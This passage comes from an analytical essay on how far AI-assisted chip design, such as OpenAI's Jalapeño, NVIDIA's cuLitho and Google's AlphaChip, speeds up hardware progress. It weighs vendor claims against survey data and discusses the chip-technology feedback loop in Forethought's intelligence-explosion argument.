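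Regular use is better evidence than a single trial, because TPU engineers would presumably stop using a tool that wasted their time. Small savings can also add up in a matrix unit, because it contains thousands of copies of the same arithmetic circuit.

### OpenAI's chip

OpenAI has made similar claims about Jalapeño, the AI chip it designed with Broadcom. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had achieved "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised. Brockman did not say how large the reductions were or what share of the chip they affected.

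In June 2026, OpenAI listed its models as only one of three reasons for reaching tape-out in nine months. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in August, gives AI more credit. It says that AI made the nine-month schedule possible by exploring designs and shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification. It also says that AI improved the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power on the chip without delaying it. In November, OpenAI added that its models had improved designs for processor cores that use RISC-V, an open instruction set.

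*‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half. Nine months is half of the shortest time in the 18-to-36-month range cited earlier for a leading-edge chip, and a quarter of the longest. It is also unclear when the nine months began. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) says that design work began in mid-2024. Nine months from then would put tape-out in spring 2025, more than a year before OpenAI showed the chip. OpenAI more likely started counting after a period of planning and early design, but neither its June nor its August announcement gives the dates.

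In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt at peak throughput as the NVIDIA systems it was compared with. This doesn't measure the benefit of AI-assisted design, because OpenAI built the chip specifically to run language models and attributes its gains to designing the chip, memory, network and software together for that job.

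## Do these gains make AI hardware improve faster?

AI design tools could speed up hardware progress by helping new chips arrive sooner or by making each chip a bigger improvement on the last.

### Shorter projects

If a share *f* of a project becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

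Suppose AI makes 12 months of work in a hypothetical 36-month programme ten times faster. That work would then take 1.2 months and the rest would still take 24, so the programme would last 25.2 months, a speed-up of 1.43 times. Speeding up the same work further would add little. Even if it took no time, the programme would last 24 months, a speed-up of 1.5 times. For a larger speed-up, AI would have to shorten some of the other 24 months.

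Saving 11 months per project may not lead companies to release chips more often, either. A company that releases a chip every year from three-year projects runs about three projects at once. If each project took 25 months, the company could keep the same schedule with about two. Its chips would suit the latest AI models better, because engineers would be planning about two years ahead instead of three, but that improvement would happen only once. The company could use the spare team to release chips more often if the foundry could make them and customers wanted them.

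### Better chips

Suppose a tool makes every generation of chips 5% better than it would have been otherwise. The first generation improves more than usual, but later generations improve at the old rate. The rate stays higher only if the tool's advantage keeps growing, say from 5% to 10% to 15%.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At an annual growth rate *r*, a one-off gain of *g* equals 12 × ln(1 + *g*)/ln(1 + *r*) months of normal progress.

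| One-off gain | If hardware improves 36% a year | 49% a year | 66% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 months | 1.5 months | 1.2 months |
| 10% | 3.7 months | 2.9 months | 2.3 months |
| 20% | 7.1 months | 5.5 months | 4.3 months |

Rahman (2024), in an older Epoch study, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured performance per chip instead of per dollar. That doubling time is equivalent to growth of about 35% a year, so a 10% gain equals nearly four months of progress, which is similar to the result above.

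The table overstates the effect of the design tools, because most of the PPA gains that firms report apply only to parts of a chip. Making a chip cheaper to produce also may not lower its price much. NVIDIA's gross margin is about 75%, so making and supplying its products costs roughly a quarter of what customers pay. If a smaller layout cut that cost by 10% and NVIDIA passed on the whole saving, prices would fall by only about 2.5%. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300, partly because Epoch counts TPUs at roughly what Google pays its suppliers and NVIDIA's chips at the price customers pay.

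A gain worth three months would also be hard to spot in the data because performance per dollar rises unevenly. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Chip companies were already using AI layout tools throughout the period, so those tools may account for some of the 49%.

If AI added a *further* 10% every year, the effect would be much larger. Performance per dollar would grow by 64% a year instead of 49%, and double every 1.4 years instead of every 1.7. No firm has published results that show this. The closest evidence is from AlphaChip's co-creator Anna Goldie, who says in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that each new TPU generation used AlphaChip for more of the chip's area, and that its lead over the alternative layouts kept growing. If so, AlphaChip's contribution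 was more than a one-off, but macro placement is only one of many things that determine a chip's performance.

Better chips also account for only part of the growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year, so higher spending contributes somewhat more than better hardware.

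### Faster masks

NVIDIA also claims a large speed-up in computational lithography, a step between design and manufacture. A foundry prints a chip's pattern by shining light through a mask. The smallest features are narrower than the light's wavelength, so the light spreads out and blurs the image. Computational lithography calculates how to distort the shapes on the mask to compensate for the blur. In one version, inverse lithography, the software works backwards from the pattern wanted on the wafer to the mask.

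These calculations can take 30 million hours of processor time for one set of masks, according to NVIDIA (2024). Its cuLitho software runs them on GPUs instead of ordinary processors. In tests with TSMC and Synopsys, they ran 45 times faster for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times faster for masks with straight edges. NVIDIA's current product page lists a 40-fold speedup for inverse lithography.

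Very little of this speedup comes from AI. NVIDIA says that generative AI doubles the speed of the GPU version by proposing a nearly finished mask, which conventional physics software then corrects. At NVIDIA's figure of a 40-fold speedup from GPUs, a calculation that took 40 hours on ordinary processors would take one hour on GPUs and half an hour with AI added, so AI would account for half an hour of the 39.5 hours saved.

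TSMC began moving cuLitho into production in 2024. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, credited the GPU work with "shortened cycle time" but gave no figure. Faster mask calculation doesn't shorten wafer processing, which comes afterwards. If mask calculation took two of the 36 weeks after tape-out in the hypothetical 104-week project, a 40-fold speed-up would shorten the project by about 2%. A foundry could also use the gain to cut costs, since NVIDIA says that 350 GPU systems can replace 40,000 ordinary ones.

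The larger benefit may be to future manufacturing processes. Singh, writing for NVIDIA in *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing*, says that faster calculation shortens the development of a new process and makes curved masks practical for whole chips. That could improve every chip made with the process, but Singh doesn't say by how much. cuLitho is an example of chips helping to make better chips, though nearly all of its speed-up comes from faster arithmetic and would remain even if AI stopped improving.

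### Have chip projects become faster?

Project outcomes have worsened in the Siemens surveys, whereas they should show some improvement if AI had made typical projects several times faster. Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* that 32% of projects succeeded with their first silicon in 2020, 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, when 75% were behind schedule. By 2026 most participants were using AI in verification, but the success rate had fallen to 5%, and Siemens EDA reports that most projects were still late.

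The 5% who reported success were only about 16 of the survey's 320 participants who worked on custom chips. In 2024, Siemens EDA also changed how it recruited participants, so the decline since then is more reliable than the longer trend.

AI probably didn't cause the decline. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points to more AI accelerators and other processors among the projects, and to more faults involving firmware, safety and security. Such a chip can fail when hardware and software interact under a real workload, even if every block passed its tests. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* also names complexity as the leading cause. Inexperience may have contributed. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says the 2024 decline was especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies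 and consumer brands that now design the chips they used to buy.

Results might have been worse without AI. Lateness is also a poor measure of speed, because a manager who expects AI to save three months will promise an earlier date. Siemens sells AI agents for verification, so it has a reason to publicise the problem. Still, if most teams could verify their designs ten times faster, we would expect them to catch more bugs before tape-out, and we see no sign of this in the surveys.

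NVIDIA's release dates don't show an acceleration either. The company now aims to release a new data-centre GPU every year, but new architectures still come about two years apart: Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Upgraded versions such as Blackwell Ultra fill the years between. NVIDIA kept to this interval while its systems became much more complicated, and both AI and higher spending may have helped. NVIDIA reported that its operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, rose 57% in a year to $9.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

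Rubin generated $20 billion of sales in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). NVIDIA calls this the fastest product ramp in the company's history. The fast ramp mostly reflects demand and manufacturing, since the design work was largely finished a year earlier.

NVIDIA's reported difficulties with Rubin Ultra, the version planned for 2027, are in manufacturing. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) describes a report that NVIDIA gave up a version with four pieces of silicon over "manufacturing execution concerns". *Probleme beim Packaging* (Schilling, 2026) identifies these as packaging problems. A week later, SemiAnalysis said that Kyber, the server rack for Rubin Ultra, had slipped by more than a year to 2028 because one of its circuit boards was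 hard to make. According to *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International, 2026), NVIDIA had also cancelled its fallback design after cloud companies objected to it. NVIDIA said that "our roadmap is intact", but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, didn't address the Kyber reports. If SemiAnalysis is right, one circuit board has delayed Kyber by more time than an AI tool would save in the invented 36-month programme.

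Google released "four new TPU systems in a single year", according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). All four belong to one generation, so the count doesn't by itself show that Google's hardware is improving faster. The 8t and 8i came out in April and the other two in November, according to *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026). The 8tx uses the 8t's architecture and adds hardware to keep sensitive data private, while the 8i Max has twice the computing power and memory of the 8i. AI may make such variants cheaper to design, but Google also has more reason to make them now that it has nearly 100 TPU customers with different needs.

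### The case for a feedback loop

None of this rules out a much faster loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the most developed argument for one. It distinguishes three loops: AI improves its own software, improves chip technology, or builds more chips with the help of robots.

In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over all the research and design work at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which makes lithography machines. The same factories then produce better chips. Those chips run more and better AI researchers, which improve the chips again.

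Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the computing power a dollar buys, the better chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling comes sooner than the last. If it yields less than a doubling, each step takes longer. Davidson and colleagues cite historical data in which each doubling of hardware research came with about five doublings of computing power per dollar, a 32-fold gain. They expect a lower return in future, because past research also relied on inputs other than thinking and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. They still estimate about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop could keep accelerating by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, though they call their numbers very rough.

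Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to build such a loop. They argue that AI models change faster than engineers can design chips for them, so chips are always somewhat out of date. Faster design could let a company develop a model and its chip together and get more out of the same silicon. The better models could then design the next chips. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026) reports that Ricursive has raised $335 million. Sequoia, which published the founders' interview, is an investor.

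Peddie writes in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that Ricursive aims to cut chip design from years to weeks, but that critics say self-improving AI has worked only on narrow tasks. If Ricursive succeeds, the 68 weeks before tape-out in the hypothetical 104-week project might shrink to four, but the 36 weeks afterwards would remain. The project would then take 40 weeks and be 2.6 times faster. That would be a huge change for the industry, though each round of using AI to design better AI chips would still take about nine months.

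Davidson and colleagues accept that there would be delays. They say a foundry can start making a new design within weeks but would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. New factories take years. They expect AI to shorten these delays as it improves, and they think the software loop will start first because a new model takes only about three months to train. Their estimate for chips may be optimistic, because a company can't go straight from a new design to mass production if nearly every first chip needs repairs, as the Siemens survey suggests.

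Limited factory capacity restricts the gains from faster design work more than the gains from better designs. When a foundry is at capacity, finishing a design early doesn't let it process more wafers. But a design that needs 10% less area yields about 11% more chips per wafer, so a better layout is most valuable when factories are full.

Limits on memory and packaging are harder to overcome with design software. AI chips often wait for data from memory, and a better arithmetic circuit does little to shorten that wait. Google doubled the memory in the 8i Max along with its computing power. Packaging joins the processor to its memory, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) lists Amkor, Siliconware and the circuit-board makers IBIDEN and Unimicron among the suppliers with which NVIDIA plans to expand manufacturing. Finished chips also need data centres,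 and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build.

The firms' evidence mainly concerns the argument's first premise, that AI can do useful chip-design work. NVCell and the changes AMD adopted from OpenAI's models support this premise well. There is also some evidence that AI makes finished chips better by small percentages, but much less evidence that it makes them arrive sooner. Little of the evidence covers the work of TSMC and ASML, although better manufacturing has been a major source of past chip improvements. cuLitho is an exception, but AI accounts for only a small part of it.

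The loop also requires each generation of AI to improve chips by more than the last one did. Vendors' rising figures can't establish this, because an increase from 10x on one task to 50x on another may reflect an easier task or a weaker baseline. A company could test it by giving successive AI models the same chip blocks, design tools and computing budget, and publishing how much each model improved the blocks. Apart from Goldie's account of AlphaChip, which gives no numbers, the firms have said almost nothing about whether the improvements grow from one generation to the next.
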